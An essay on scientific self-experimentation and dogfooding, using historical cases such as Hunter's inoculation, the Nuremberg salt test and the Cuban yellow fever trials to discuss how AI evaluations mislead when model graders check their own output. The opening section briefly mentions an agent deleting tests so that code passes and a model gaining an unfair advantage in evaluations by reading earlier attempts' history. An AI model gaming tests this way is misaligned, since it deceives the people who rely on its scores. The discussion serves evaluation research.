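# Scientific self-experimentation and the risks of researchers trusting their own tools

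## What self-experiments and dogfooding are, and how they can mislead

In 1984, the physician Barry Marshall swallowed a germ to find out whether it caused a disease. A researcher studying whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is reliable can do something similar by asking that model to help judge the test results. Only Marshall risked his health, but both draw part of their evidence from the thing under test. They get an unusually close view of it and may have trouble seeing it as an outsider would.

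A self-experiment is a study in which the investigator is also a subject, either the only one or one volunteer among many. Trying a remedy out of curiosity is not in itself a study, though the line is blurry. In *Self-censorship*, a paper on whether journals should publish self-experiments, Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) define research roughly as planned work with a documented method whose results apply to other people. They point out that many well-known self-experiments probably began as attempts at treatment, even when the experimenter later sought to publish.

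Dogfooding, from the phrase "eating your own dog food", is a company's everyday use of its own product, often before release and partly to find faults. For example, a software firm's staff might write their memos in an unfinished version of the firm's word processor. Usually nobody has framed a hypothesis or chosen a measurement, and the staff notice faults when they interrupt their work.

The AI cases involve a few more terms. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text plausibly, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Its transcript is the record of what it wrote, reasoned and did during the task. A model grader is an AI model that scores or reviews an AI model's output. The model it grades may be a rival's product, an earlier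 version of the grader or a copy of it. Alignment is whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, and also the research that tries to ensure this. For example, an agent asked to repair code so that it passes its tests has an alignment problem, rather than a skill problem, if it deletes the tests.

### Subject, instrument and judge

Any test has three roles. The subject is the thing being tested, the instrument measures it, and the judge decides what the result means. In a trial of a fever drug, the patients are the subjects, a thermometer is the instrument, and a statistician who has never met the patients may be the judge. Keeping the roles separate makes errors easier to find. If the thermometer reads two degrees high, someone can discover the error by putting it in ice water, without knowing anything about the drug.

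Researchers can easily confuse the subject of a test with the instrument when the subject produces fluent text. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the AI company Anthropic for engineers who test agents, gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight, but the test has to check the airline's database for a reservation. The instrument can also be at fault when the subject is fine. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, where the grading software rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…" and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed these faults and used a less restrictive set-up, the same model scored 95%.

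In a self-experiment the investigator is both subject and judge, which Pugh and his co-authors call a "dual role". Some studies also depend on the investigator's own reports as measurements. A laboratory can examine a piece of stomach lining without asking its owner anything, but pain, mood and clarity of thought have no such external measure, so the person who took the drug must report its effects. *Citizen Health Science*, a paper on health research in which lay people take part, questions whether many people can do this well, because measuring changes in oneself takes great dedication and everyone has biases about their own interests and choices.

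Dogfooding merges the roles differently. The subject is the product, which is separate from the people who use it. But those people are the instrument, since they notice a fault when it annoys them, and their employer is the judge. Many of them built the product, and all of their salaries depend on it.

When a model grades its own output, it is both subject and instrument, while the researcher is still the judge, at least nominally. A researcher who reads only the model's summary of ten thousand transcripts has handed much of the judging to the model too. The model's role can also extend beyond grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report released with the model, states that staff used the model to debug its own evaluation software.

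### Why people test on themselves

The most obvious reason to test on oneself, or to use one's own tool, is speed. An investigator who is also the subject has nobody to recruit, and a programmer who runs into a fault can repair it within hours. This rough testing may be good enough early on. Anthropic writes in its guide that teams building agents get "surprisingly far" on manual testing, dogfooding and intuition. It also explains that early changes tend to have large, obvious effects, which show up even in a small sample, and the same reasoning would apply to medicine. Later, when users complain that the agent feels worse, the team has no measurement to tell a real decline from chance.

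People who test on themselves also notice things that nobody thought to ask about, such as a symptom missing from a side-effects questionnaire. *First-in-human to proof-of-concept*, a review of small early studies in human physiology and drug development, uses the old self-experiments to illustrate that carefully observing a handful of people can still sometimes teach more than a large population study. The AI counterpart is reading transcripts one by one. It is slow, but a reader may discover that an agent failed because its instructions were ambiguous, which the score alone would not show.

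Another reason for self-experimentation is fairness to the volunteers who come later. Lawrence Altman, a physician who wrote a history of medical self-experiments, saw "a degree of altruism" in the practice. He said in a Daily Herald article that patients should find it reassuring when a researcher takes a risk before asking anyone else to take it. Self-experimentation also makes consent simpler. The physicist Rosalyn Yalow, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1977, said that her laboratory always used its own members because only they could give truly informed consent. Pugh and colleagues accept a version of this argument for a lone experimenter, because the researcher and the participant are the same person and one cannot manipulate the other. They are more cautious about teams, where a junior member may find it hard to refuse.

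Altman's remark about reassurance points to another motive, showing confidence. A doctor who takes the first dose, or a company that runs its payroll on its own software, demonstrates belief in a way that an advertisement cannot. But sincere people have been wrong, and some doctors tolerate more risk than their patients would. A company's example is even weaker if its employees aren't allowed to use a rival's product, because their use of the company's own then gives customers no evidence that it is good.

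### Four ways to be misled

Self-experimenters' expectations can bias their reports. A physician who is sure that a tonic cures headaches drinks some at noon and writes that evening that the day's headache was milder than usual. The physician is being honest, but is comparing the headache with a remembered average, and expectation can easily distort memory. AI graders have a related weakness called self-preference, a tendency to rate their own or a related model's output above equally good work from elsewhere. This can affect scores in a similar way even if the cause doesn't resemble human hope.

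The thing being tested can also affect the tester's judgment. Suppose a chemist takes a drug that produces a strong feeling of insight and, while the feeling lasts, records that the drug improves reasoning. The measurement fails because of the effect the chemist wanted to measure. Software affects judgment more slowly, through habit. Staff who have worked around a fault for six months stop noticing it, and may assume a colleague reported it long ago. Something similar could happen to researchers who plan, write and check their work with one model every day, if they gradually come to find its way of putting things natural.

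A tester may be unlike the people who will later use the product or take the drug. An engineer finds her photo program simple because she remembers which of its nine menus holds the print command. In medicine, Pugh and his co-authors write that results from one individual are hard to generalise and sometimes mislead. *Citizen Health Science* points out that bodies may react differently from one another, and that the same body may react differently at different times. Automated tests of AI systems can also be unrepresentative, and Anthropic warns that they create false confidence when they do not match how people really use the product.

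Last, the tool and the subject may share a fault, so the test cannot show it. For example, a model that treats 1900 as a leap year writes a calendar program, and a copy of that model checks the program and finds nothing wrong. This is probably the hardest of the four problems to notice while running the test, because the result looks the same as a successful check.

A checker's usefulness depends on whether it misses the same kinds of errors that the model makes. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its tasks and a checker misses 10% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the kind of error, 1% of tasks end with an uncaught error (0.1 × 0.1). If the checker misses exactly the errors that the model makes, the figure is 10%, and the check has achieved nothing. Both checkers might have the same good record on other people's work, so a researcher could not tell from the record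 which one she had.

### Blinding, controls and replication

Blinding means keeping subjects or judges from knowing which treatment or source they are dealing with. A control is a comparison case that differs only in the factor under test. A self-experimenter can have both with a colleague's help. Suppose a scientist suspects that caffeine spoils her sleep. A colleague fills ten identical capsules, five with caffeine and five with flour, shuffles and numbers them, and keeps a list of which is which. She takes one each afternoon and ranks the ten nights from best to worst before seeing the list. She is both the subject and the one measuring, but her expectations about caffeine can't bias the ranking because she doesn't know which capsules contained it. The five caffeine days can fall among the ten in 252 equally likely ways, so if caffeine made no difference to her sleep, the chance that they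 would match her five worst nights exactly is 1 in 252.

The blinding fails if the caffeine makes her hands shake, because she will guess which capsule she took. Even a clean result applies only to her own sleep.

Blinding a model grader would mean hiding which system wrote each answer. Removing the name may not be enough, since the answer's style could still reveal the system. Controls are easier to apply. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. A team that checks only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything. Testing the agent on questions it should answer from memory would reveal this problem.

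Replication means repeating the test, preferably with other people and other instruments. Tests of language models need it even for a single task, because the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. An employee who tries it three times and remembers the best attempt will therefore judge it very differently from one who needed it to work every time.

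Repeating a test helps only if the attempts are independent. If every run uses a computer with too little memory, all the runs may fail for that one reason. Shared conditions can also inflate results. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier attempts. Repetition doesn't remove a shared fault in judgment either, so the copy that wrongly accepted 1900 as a leap year will probably accept it again however often it rereads the work.

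A checker can share the faults of what it checks, so it needs its own test. In calibration, human experts score a sample of the same work, and researchers look for places where the model grader's scores differ from the experts'. Researchers can also plant faults to see whether the checkers find them. This gives a known right answer, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A third option is an outside check, a test run or judged by people who did not build the thing tested and do not depend on its success. Anthropic recommends combining several methods, using an image from safety engineering in which layers of defence are slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the last. The image assumes that the holes are in different places, but checks by a product's own makers, or by copies of one model, may all miss the same faults.

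Close observation is still useful, and for some purposes a single case is enough. One crash proves that a program can crash, and one survivor refutes the claim that nobody could survive. It is much harder to show that something is safe or reliable. If a drug harms half of the people who take it, a lone self-experimenter still has an even chance of being unharmed. Physicians, programmers and alignment researchers therefore need to work out when being close to the thing they are testing gives them knowledge, and what else they need before anyone can trust their conclusions.

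## Physicians as their own subjects before blind trials, 1767 to 1892

### John Hunter's one sample

One of the most famous self-experiments in medicine, by the Scottish surgeon John Hunter, may have been performed on somebody else. In the 1760s Hunter was working in London and, like many doctors, believed that a single poison caused both gonorrhoea and syphilis. Gonorrhoea usually causes a discharge from the urethra, the tube that carries urine out of the body. Syphilis begins with a sore, called a chancre, and can later spread to the throat, skin and bones. Hunter thought an inoculation could prove that the two diseases had the same cause.

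In *A Treatise on the Venereal Disease*, first published in 1786, Hunter dates the start of the experiment to May 1767. The experimenter dipped a lancet in a gonorrhoea patient's discharge and punctured the subject's foreskin and glans once each. Both places itched within two days. A chancre formed on the foreskin in a little over three days and another on the glans in about ten, and a gland in the right groin swelled. Hunter used mercury, the standard remedy, but stopped short of a full cure to see where the disease would break out next. An ulcer appeared on a tonsil, and about three months later copper-coloured blotches appeared on the skin. The experiment, including the eventual cure, took about three years.

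Hunter concluded that matter from a gonorrhoea will produce chancres, and therefore that gonorrhoea and syphilis were the same disease. He described syphilis well, but his conclusion was wrong, probably because of the sample. Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020), in *History of Human Challenge Studies*, think it likely that the patient who supplied the discharge had both diseases. Three years of careful observation could show how the illness progressed, but not whether the lancet had carried one infection or two, because every symptom came from that one lancet.

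Hunter knew that mercury cured chancres and the later stages of syphilis but did nothing for gonorrhoea, which was a clue that something was wrong. He called this remarkable, and explained it by saying that the same poison acts differently on moist, secreting surfaces and on ordinary skin. He also held, as a general principle, that two diseases cannot be active in the same part of the body at once, which gave him little reason to worry about a donor with two infections.

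John Hunter knew how to make a comparison. According to the James Lind Library's *John Hunter*, he secretly gave some patients bread pills instead of mercury and found that they always got well, though some perhaps more slowly. He could have made a similar comparison for the inoculation by taking discharge from several donors. If only some of the samples produced chancres, the donors must have differed in some way.

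Other people soon produced similar results, but they did not settle the matter. In 1809 Edwards, in *To the Editors of the Medical and Physical Journal*, described infecting himself twice. Matter from a patient's chancre, applied to his urethra, gave him what he took for gonorrhoea. After a cure he put gonorrhoeal matter under his foreskin and got an ulcer that did not look much like a chancre. He left it untreated, and it neither grew nor caused a swelling in the groin. In a note beneath the letter, the editor compared three experiments with gonorrhoeal matter. Hunter had produced a chancre, Edwards a doubtful ulcer, and a Dr Harrison no irritation at all. The editor argued that gonorrhoea has many causes and only the truly venereal kind produces chancres. By that argument, no failed inoculation could count against Hunter, because any failure could be explained by the donor having had the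 wrong kind of gonorrhoea.

The French physician Philippe Ricord later distinguished gonorrhoea from syphilis using far more cases than Hunter had. According to *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* (2026), a review of the history of the gonorrhoea bacterium, he performed more than 2,500 human inoculations. Other doctors used the same method on people who could not refuse. Jamrozik and Selgelid describe Irish, German and Russian doctors who injected babies and children with material from venereal patients between 1800 and 1880, and at least one baby died. Hunter's reputation had made his error harder to correct. According to an online medical bibliography's entry for *A treatise on the venereal disease*, his experiment held back knowledge of both diseases.

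Hunter never names the subject. Moore (2009), in *John Hunter (1728-1793)*, writes that it was "almost certainly himself". Jamrozik and Selgelid find no evidence for this from Hunter's own time and think another man more likely, since Hunter is known to have tried to pass gonorrhoea to other people through the skin. The self-experiment had become an accepted story by 1881, when Simon, in *The Value of Experiment in Preventive Medicine*, told a medical congress that it had probably shortened Hunter's life. The 2026 review still calls it self-inoculation. Hunter's book doesn't settle the question, because although he mentions an itch and a pricking pain on swallowing, a patient could have told him about both. The scientific error is the same whoever the subject was, but if it was another man, Hunter left him with half-treated syphilis for most of three years in order to watch it, which is a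 much worse thing to have done.

### Hahnemann's bark and the Nuremberg salt test

In 1790 the German physician Samuel Hahnemann was translating a textbook by the Scottish physician William Cullen, who wrote that cinchona bark, the source of quinine, cured malaria by strengthening the stomach. Hahnemann doubted this and, while healthy, took large doses of the bark for several days. His feet and fingertips went cold, his heart raced, and he felt anxious, flushed and thirsty. Each attack lasted two or three hours and came back only when he took another dose. The symptoms seemed to him very like malarial fever without the shivering, and he inferred that the bark cured the fever because it could also cause it.

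From this he built homeopathy, which treats a disease with tiny amounts of a substance that would produce similar symptoms in a healthy person. *Against all odds*, a paper on homeopathy's lasting popularity, dates the first statement of its principles to 1796 and traces their groundwork to self-experimentation. It also notes that independent replication had little importance in homeopathy from the beginning.

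Hahnemann had a sort of control, because his symptoms stopped when he stopped taking the bark. But he always knew when he had taken it and what he was looking for. Quinine does not normally give healthy people a malarial fever, although too much of it causes nausea and ringing in the ears. Perhaps he was unusually sensitive to the bark or had previously had malaria. Testing the bark on ten other healthy volunteers would have shown him how unusual his reaction was.

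Homeopaths called such tests on healthy people provings. In 1834 Friedrich Wilhelm von Hoven, Nuremberg's senior public health official, attacked homeopathy under a pseudonym. Johann Jacob Reuter, the only homeopathic physician left in the city, dared him to try an extremely weak dilution of table salt, claiming the odds were ten to one that he would feel something extraordinary. *Inventing the randomized double blind trial* (Stolberg 2006, James Lind Library) reports that several pharmacists and doctors on von Hoven's side first tried the salt individually. In 1835 the critics invited the public to a tavern for a larger test. They had set a minimum of 50 people, and more than 120 came.

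The organisers explained the whole design to the audience before starting. They prepared the dilution as Reuter had specified, dissolving one grain of salt in 100 drops of distilled snow water and then diluting the solution a hundredfold 29 times. Two pharmacists had taken two days off work, bathed and bought new scales so that nobody could blame the result on traces of ordinary medicines.

According to modern chemistry, the precautions hardly mattered. A grain of salt, about 65 milligrams, contains roughly 7 × 10²⁰ pairs of sodium and chloride ions. Each dilution keeps a hundredth of them, so probably none of the original salt is left after the eleventh, and 18 more dilutions follow. Chemists in 1835 didn't know how many molecules a grain contained, so nobody could do this calculation and they had to find out by experiment.

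Löhner's *Die Homoöopathischen Kochsalzversuche zu Nürnberg*, the organisers' own account, describes how they kept the vials' contents secret. One man numbered 100 vials, mixed them up and stood 50 on each of two tables. The vials on the right received the salt dilution and those on the left plain distilled snow water. He listed which numbers held which liquid, sealed the list and gave it to a committee, whose members added their own seals. The organisers then moved all the vials to a third table and mixed them again. A committee member handed them out and wrote each person's name and vial number on a second list, which the committee also sealed.

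The man who wrote the first list might have recognised a vial from its number, but he did not choose who received it. The people handing out the vials could see the numbers but didn't know what they meant. The participants had only a vial of clear liquid. Because neither group knew what the vials contained, this is now called a double-blind design.

The committee gave out 47 vials that evening and seven more afterwards, 54 in all. Three weeks later, 50 people had reported back, either at a second meeting or in writing, and the committee opened the lists only then. Eight of the 50 had noticed anything unusual, of whom five had taken the salt dilution and three had taken water. A ninth man also reported symptoms, but he had known he was taking salt, so he should not be counted.

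Five against three favours Reuter, but it is very weak evidence. Suppose that 25 of the 50 had taken salt and 25 water. If the salt did nothing, five or more of the eight people with symptoms would still be in the salt group about 35% of the time. If Reuter's odds of ten to one were right, about 23 of the 25 who took salt should have felt something. The organisers concluded that he was wrong, and that the effects homeopaths reported came from imagination and preconceived opinion, if not fraud.

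They seem to have been aware of a weakness that their sealed lists could not fix. Most of the participants probably opposed homeopathy. As Stolberg explains, an opponent could damage Reuter's case without knowing what was in his vial, by reporting that he had felt nothing. If everyone did so, the two groups would look identical even if the salt worked. The design would have needed participants who thought the salt might do something.

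Homeopaths in Milwaukee later ran almost exactly that test. According to *A Crucial Test of Homœopathic Medicines* (1880), each physician received ten numbered vials of sugar pellets. One vial contained a thirtieth dilution of aconite, a poisonous plant, and the other nine contained only alcohol. The physicians, who had to know aconite's symptoms well and have faith in the dilution, were asked to identify the aconite vial by its effects. By March 1880 the organisers had sent packages to 25 physicians. The James Lind Library's *Early use of blind assessment in a homeopathic scientific experiment* reports that nine replied and none had picked the aconite. Nine people guessing at random would all be wrong 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so the result is about what guesswork would produce. It is less clear why the others never replied, though some may have noticed nothing and preferred not to say so.

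Without blinding, even a reluctant tester could be persuaded. A Viennese doctor named Watzke carried out provings of the same table salt. McNeil's *The Provings of Natrum Muriaticum* (1890) quotes him as writing that he would much rather have upheld the larger doses, but "alas!" felt compelled to declare for the higher dilutions. His reluctance sounds sincere and makes him a persuasive witness, but anyone, reluctant or not, who takes a remedy and then pays close attention to his body for a week will find an itch, a headache or a bad night.

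### Cocaine as an anaesthetic and a habit

Cocaine is much harder to disguise than salt water because people can feel its effects. In 1884 several doctors were taking it knowingly. Sigmund Freud, then a 28-year-old neurologist in Vienna, bought some that spring and swallowed a twentieth of a gram when he was tired. He felt cheerful and able to work. In his essay *Über Coca*, published that July, he reported testing the drug's effect on hunger, sleep and fatigue about a dozen times on himself. He wrote that the good mood was no different from a healthy person's, and that one soon found it hard to believe one had taken a drug at all. He also noticed that cocaine numbed the mouth, and suggested at the end of the essay that this property might have further uses.

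Freud's colleague Karl Koller, an eye doctor, found the most important medical use of cocaine. In September 1884 Koller put a cocaine solution into one of a frog's eyes. The frog did not flinch when he touched that eye, but it reacted normally when he touched the other. He and a colleague then put the solution in their own eyes and felt no pain when they touched them with a pin. Surgeons could soon use cocaine to operate on the eyes of patients who were awake. Self-experiment worked well in this case because the effect was large, began within minutes and stayed in one place, the untreated eye served as a control, and anyone present could repeat the test.

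In New York, the surgeon William Halsted read about Koller's discovery. He and his colleagues injected cocaine into one another and found that a small amount beside the trunk of a nerve would numb the whole region the nerve supplied. An injection near the hinge of the jaw could numb the lower teeth on that side. Surgeons and dentists still use this technique, called a nerve block, with safer drugs. The experimenters were good subjects because they could describe exactly where the numbness began and ended, and a colleague could check with a needle.

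Halsted became addicted, as did several of the others, including his friend Richard Hall. In September 1885 Halsted published an article on cocaine in the *New York Medical Journal* whose opening sentence begins "Neither indifferent as to which of how many possibilities may best explain" and continues for more than a hundred words without reaching a clear point. Biographers have usually taken it as a sign of the drug's effect on him. One bad article cannot prove that, although in the same sentence he blames poor health for leaving an earlier paper unfinished. He entered a hospital for treatment in 1886 and went on to a distinguished career at Johns Hopkins while depending on morphine for much of his life.

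Halsted was right about cocaine's effect on nerves in the same months that he was losing control of his own use of the drug. Cocaine injected into the forearm doesn't prevent the person injected, or a colleague, from testing whether a finger is numb. But to judge whether he is taking too much, or still writing clearly, he has to use the brain that the cocaine has reached.

Freud's essay has the same fault in a milder form. He reported that even repeated doses of cocaine left him with no craving, and took his own experience as a guide to other people's. But he was swallowing small amounts now and then, while Halsted and his colleagues injected the drug. Freud also encouraged a friend, the physiologist Ernst von Fleischl-Marxow, to use cocaine to break a morphine habit. Fleischl-Marxow was soon taking large quantities of cocaine while still using morphine. In early 1885 Freud measured his own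 grip strength and reaction times before and after a dose. He found improvements, and suspected that they came mainly from his better mood. These measurements were more objective than his impressions, but he still knew every time whether he had taken the drug.

Some doctors were already objecting to self-experimentation. *No Right to Trifle with Human Life* (1886) reprints a passage from *Medical Record* that called a man who tries a new drug on himself without first finding out its strength "a fool, albeit a noble one". *Death of Dr. C. K. Gregg* (1888) reports that a young Texas physician shot himself while recording how cocaine affected him. His colleagues supposed that the drug had made him temporarily insane, in which case it would have left the only observer unable to judge its effects.

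### Pettenkofer's cholera drink

By 1892 many doctors accepted that Robert Koch had found the cause of cholera, a curved bacterium they called the comma bacillus. Max von Pettenkofer, the Munich professor who had made hygiene a laboratory science, thought it was only part of the cause. Burnett's *Ingestion / The X Factor* explains this view in the letters Pettenkofer used, with *x* for the germ, *y* for a condition of the place, and *z* for the person's susceptibility. Pettenkofer thought disease broke out when all three came together.

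*The Work of Max von Pettenkofer* (1901), an obituary signed J. S. H., sets out his reasons sympathetically. Direct contact with cholera patients seemed to carry little danger. Travellers repeatedly brought the germs to certain towns without ever starting an epidemic. In Munich, typhoid rose when the groundwater level fell, and Pettenkofer inferred that an epidemic also needed dry, porous, dirty soil. He wanted cities to build sewers and supply enough water to flush them, and regarded quarantine as useless. Munich built its drains and typhoid almost disappeared. The obituarist thought that Pettenkofer's views contained an important element of truth, but that by 1901 few people would follow him in denying that drinking water commonly spread these diseases.

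The experiment had a sensible aim, which Oppenheimer and Susser (2007), in *The Context and Challenge of von Pettenkofer's Contributions to Epidemiology*, describe as refuting the claim that the bacillus alone was sufficient to cause cholera. If *y* was missing in Munich that autumn, Pettenkofer expected the germ to do little harm there. On 7 October 1892, just after cholera had killed 8,200 people in Hamburg, he drank a fresh culture in front of witnesses. He had first neutralised his stomach acid, one of his defences, with soda. He was 74, with sugar in his urine and no teeth left, and he refused friends' offers to take his place.

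Pettenkofer drank a culture of comma bacilli, had watery diarrhoea full of them, and recovered. His pupil Rudolf Emmerich also drank a culture, with much the same result, according to the obituary. Pettenkofer considered his views confirmed.

Pettenkofer's survival showed that not everyone who swallows the bacillus becomes dangerously ill, which Koch also accepted. Koch wrote in *Die Cholera in Deutschland während des Winters 1892 bis 1893* that people differ greatly in their susceptibility to cholera and that some infected people have such mild cases that they usually escape notice. Pettenkofer's own *z* allowed for the same thing. So even if he was right about the three factors, he could not tell whether the Munich soil or his own constitution had saved him.

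Calling the result negative is also odd. The bacilli had multiplied in Pettenkofer's gut and he had diarrhoea, which a doctor today would probably call mild cholera. Jamrozik and Selgelid, apparently describing the same pair of experiments, report that two scientists infected themselves in 1892, that one developed clinical cholera, and that this counted as significant evidence that the microbe caused the disease. The historian Andrew Mendelsohn writes that everyone, including Koch, accepted that Pettenkofer had survived and puzzled over it.

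Koch defended the claim that cholera spreads through water by reviving an older argument about missing cases, which also applies well to the drink. In 1866 some households in East London found small eels in their water pipes, which proved that the water company had let unfiltered river water through. The statistician William Farr blamed that water for a cholera outbreak. His opponents objected that many houses on the same supply had no cholera. Farr replied that hundreds of houses had no eels either, and nobody would conclude from this that the company had never delivered any. An eel-free house shows very little about whether the next house has eels.

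Friedrich Löffler, a follower of Koch, applied the point to the professors. Stricker's *Studien* quotes him as saying that if more of them had tried the experiment, some would probably have fallen seriously ill and died. Suppose the dose makes one person in four severely ill. Two drinkers would both escape severe illness 56% of the time (0.75²). If Pettenkofer's theory made their escape certain, the result would favour his theory by less than two to one, which is weak evidence compared with that from epidemics. It would take 11 drinkers to have a 95% chance of at least one severe case. Others had also swallowed the bacillus, among them the bacteriologist Emanuel Klein in England. *A Reply to Some of the Arguments That Have Been Advanced*, a defence of Koch's bacillus, objected that Klein had "proved nothing positive" because predisposition matters so much in cholera.

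Even 11 healthy drinkers in Munich would not have shown that the soil protected them. To show that, Pettenkofer needed a similar group to drink the same culture in a place where *y* was present, which would have been unethical. He also had no way to identify such a place except by whether cholera broke out there. *Cholera*, a summary of the German debate, records his admission that he could not specify how wet or dry the ground had to be. With *y* defined so loosely, nearly any outcome of the drink could be reconciled with his theory. Even if he had died, his friends could have blamed his age or a temporary change in the Munich soil.

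### What only the salt test had

Pettenkofer and the Nuremberg organisers both had witnesses, but Pettenkofer had only one glass and nothing to compare it with. The Nuremberg salt test included a second set of vials, identical except for the grain of salt, and the vials were shuffled so that nobody could choose who received which. Without the 25 or so people who drank plain water, the five who felt something after the salt would have looked like successes for Reuter. The results from the water drinkers showed that people noticed odd sensations even without the salt.

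Hunter, Freud, Halsted and Pettenkofer had no independent check on their results, and each would have needed a different kind. Hunter needed samples from more donors. Sealed lists would not have helped him, since his lancet would have carried syphilis whether or not anyone knew the sample's source. Blinding would probably have failed for Freud, who could have recognised cocaine from the numbness in his mouth. For questions about mood and judgment, he and Halsted needed an observer who had not taken the drug.

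The organisers in Nuremberg had also announced their procedure before anyone drank, so they could not decide afterwards what would count as a success. They recorded the four people who never reported and the seven vials that went out late. Because they knew that a group of sceptics was poorly suited to detecting subtle effects, they asked the homeopaths to run the same test themselves, with other dilutions, and to publish whatever they found.

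## Self-experiments that needed a controlled study to persuade, 1900 to 1994

### Three infections in Cuba

In August 1900, the members of a US Army medical board in Cuba agreed to let mosquitoes that had fed on yellow fever patients bite them. Yellow fever is a viral disease that can damage the liver and cause internal bleeding, and an epidemic could kill half of those infected in a population with no previous exposure. Two of the board's four doctors caught it that summer, and one died. The board was right that mosquitoes spread the disease, but the survivors recognised that these two infections did not prove it.

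Most doctors at the time blamed yellow fever on fomites, meaning clothes, bedding and other objects soiled by patients. The Cuban physician Carlos Finlay had blamed mosquitoes since 1881. According to *Henry Rose Carter*, a biography of an American quarantine officer, Finlay performed 102 experimental inoculations and believed some had caused yellow fever, but other doctors remained sceptical. Carter had found a clue in Mississippi in 1898. After the first patient arrived at an isolated farmhouse, two or three weeks usually passed before anyone else there fell ill. From then on, a visitor who spent a few hours in the house could be ill within a week. The delay would make sense if the germ had to spend time inside an insect before it could infect anyone.

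Major Walter Reed, who led the board, went back to Washington in early August and left Jesse Lazear in charge of the mosquitoes. On 16 August Lazear let one bite him, ten days after it had fed on a patient with a very mild case. *The Etiology of Yellow Fever* (Reed, Carroll and colleagues, 1901) lists eleven people who took such bites that month, and the first nine, including Lazear, had no symptoms. Aristides Agramonte, another member of the board, recalled in a memoir that Lazear's good health had almost completely discredited the theory among the investigators themselves (reprinted in Pierce and Writer, *Solving the Mystery of Yellow Fever*).

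On 27 August the fourth member, James Carroll, let a weak mosquito feed on his arm because it might otherwise have died. Four days later he had a fever, and he became dangerously ill with yellow fever before recovering. But three days before the bite he had spent half an hour in an autopsy room where Agramonte had dissected a yellow fever victim the previous day, and two days after the bite he had visited a hospital that treated many yellow fever patients. Carroll himself at first blamed one of these places. Reed and his colleagues countered that a young soldier with no immunity regularly cleaned the autopsy table and had never caught the disease, and that Carroll already felt tired when he reached the hospital. These arguments made the mosquito a more likely source, but they could not rule out the alternatives.

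The best early case was Private William Dean, who let four mosquitoes bite him on 31 August, including the one that had bitten Carroll. He began to feel ill five days later. Dean had not visited Havana for almost two months and had hardly left the army post. The doctor who diagnosed yellow fever did not know how Dean had been exposed, so the theory could not have influenced the diagnosis. Yellow fever was also rare at the post. Of the roughly 1,400 residents without immunity, 16 caught it in the 24 weeks to mid-October, an average of about 1 in 2,000 per week.

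Lazear's death added less to the evidence, because nobody knew the species of the mosquito that bit him or whom it had bitten before, and he worked among patients every day. On 13 September he was collecting blood at the hospital when a stray mosquito settled on his hand, and he let it finish feeding. He fell ill five days later and died on 25 September. He had told his colleagues that his harmless bite in August led him to think he was partly immune. The board later found that a mosquito must feed on a patient during the first three days of the illness and then usually needs about twelve days in warm weather before it can infect anyone. The August mosquito had fed on a patient's fifth day of illness and bitten Lazear only ten days later, so his self-experiment gave him a false negative that may have contributed to his death.

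Agramonte wrote that the three cases were "not sufficient proof" and that only Dean's was really beyond question. The board published them in a preliminary note that October and planned a larger study.

### Camp Lazear

On 20 November 1900 the board opened an experimental camp, named after Lazear, in an uncultivated field about a mile from the nearest town. Only the board and three immune staff members could come and go. Anyone without immunity who left could not return. Staff took each susceptible resident's temperature and pulse three times a day. With one exception, the board waited until a volunteer had been there longer than yellow fever's incubation period before exposing him, so anyone who had arrived infected would have fallen ill before his test began.

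Twelve people without immunity were living in the camp when the experiments started. The board chose five of them to be bitten by mosquitoes, and four developed yellow fever in the week from 8 December. The other seven stayed well, although they lived in neighbouring tents, ate the same food and breathed the same air. A group of Havana physicians confirmed the diagnoses. Reed wrote to a friend that all of them except Finlay thought the mosquito theory wild, so they had no wish to see it succeed.

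To test whether fomites, such as soiled bedding and clothes, spread yellow fever, the board built a small, heated wooden building with screened windows that let in little sunlight or fresh air. On 30 November a doctor, Robert Cooke, and two soldiers unpacked boxes of sheets and blankets soiled with patients' vomit, urine and faeces, and shook them to spread any germ through the room. They slept there for 20 nights. Two more pairs of men followed, sleeping in nightshirts that patients had worn throughout their illness. Over 63 days, none of the seven men caught yellow fever.

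The second building was clean and well ventilated. Staff had disinfected everything in it with steam, and a wire screen divided it into two rooms. On 21 December they released 15 mosquitoes that had fed on patients into the larger room. A civilian volunteer, John Moran, went in three times over two days, for about an hour in all, and let them bite him. He fell ill on Christmas morning. Two men who slept for 18 nights on the other side of the screen, breathing the same air, stayed healthy. The result is striking but rests on a single case, because a second man who entered the mosquito room a week later did not fall ill. Many of the mosquitoes had died by then, and the survivors that bit him may not have been infectious yet.

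Altogether, six of the seven people the board tried to infect through bites at the camp developed yellow fever, while none of the seven who slept among the soiled bedding did. If the method of exposure made no difference and six of these fourteen people were going to fall ill anyway, the chance that all six would be in the bitten group is 1 in 429. But chance did not decide who was in which group, as that calculation assumes. Agramonte recalled that volunteers preferred the filthy bedding to the mosquitoes. All seven men in the bedding building were American, while four of the six who fell ill from bites were recent Spanish immigrants, so the Americans might have been harder to infect. The board answered this objection by later giving yellow fever to two of the men from the bedding building through mosquito bites.

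The board could also compare bites given at different times after the mosquitoes had fed on a patient. Fourteen mosquitoes bit one man after four days, with no effect. The seven still alive bit someone a week later, again with no effect. On the seventeenth day the last four bit the first man again, and he fell ill. Finlay often used mosquitoes within a week of their feeding on a patient, which probably explains why he couldn't prove his theory for two decades, even though it was right.

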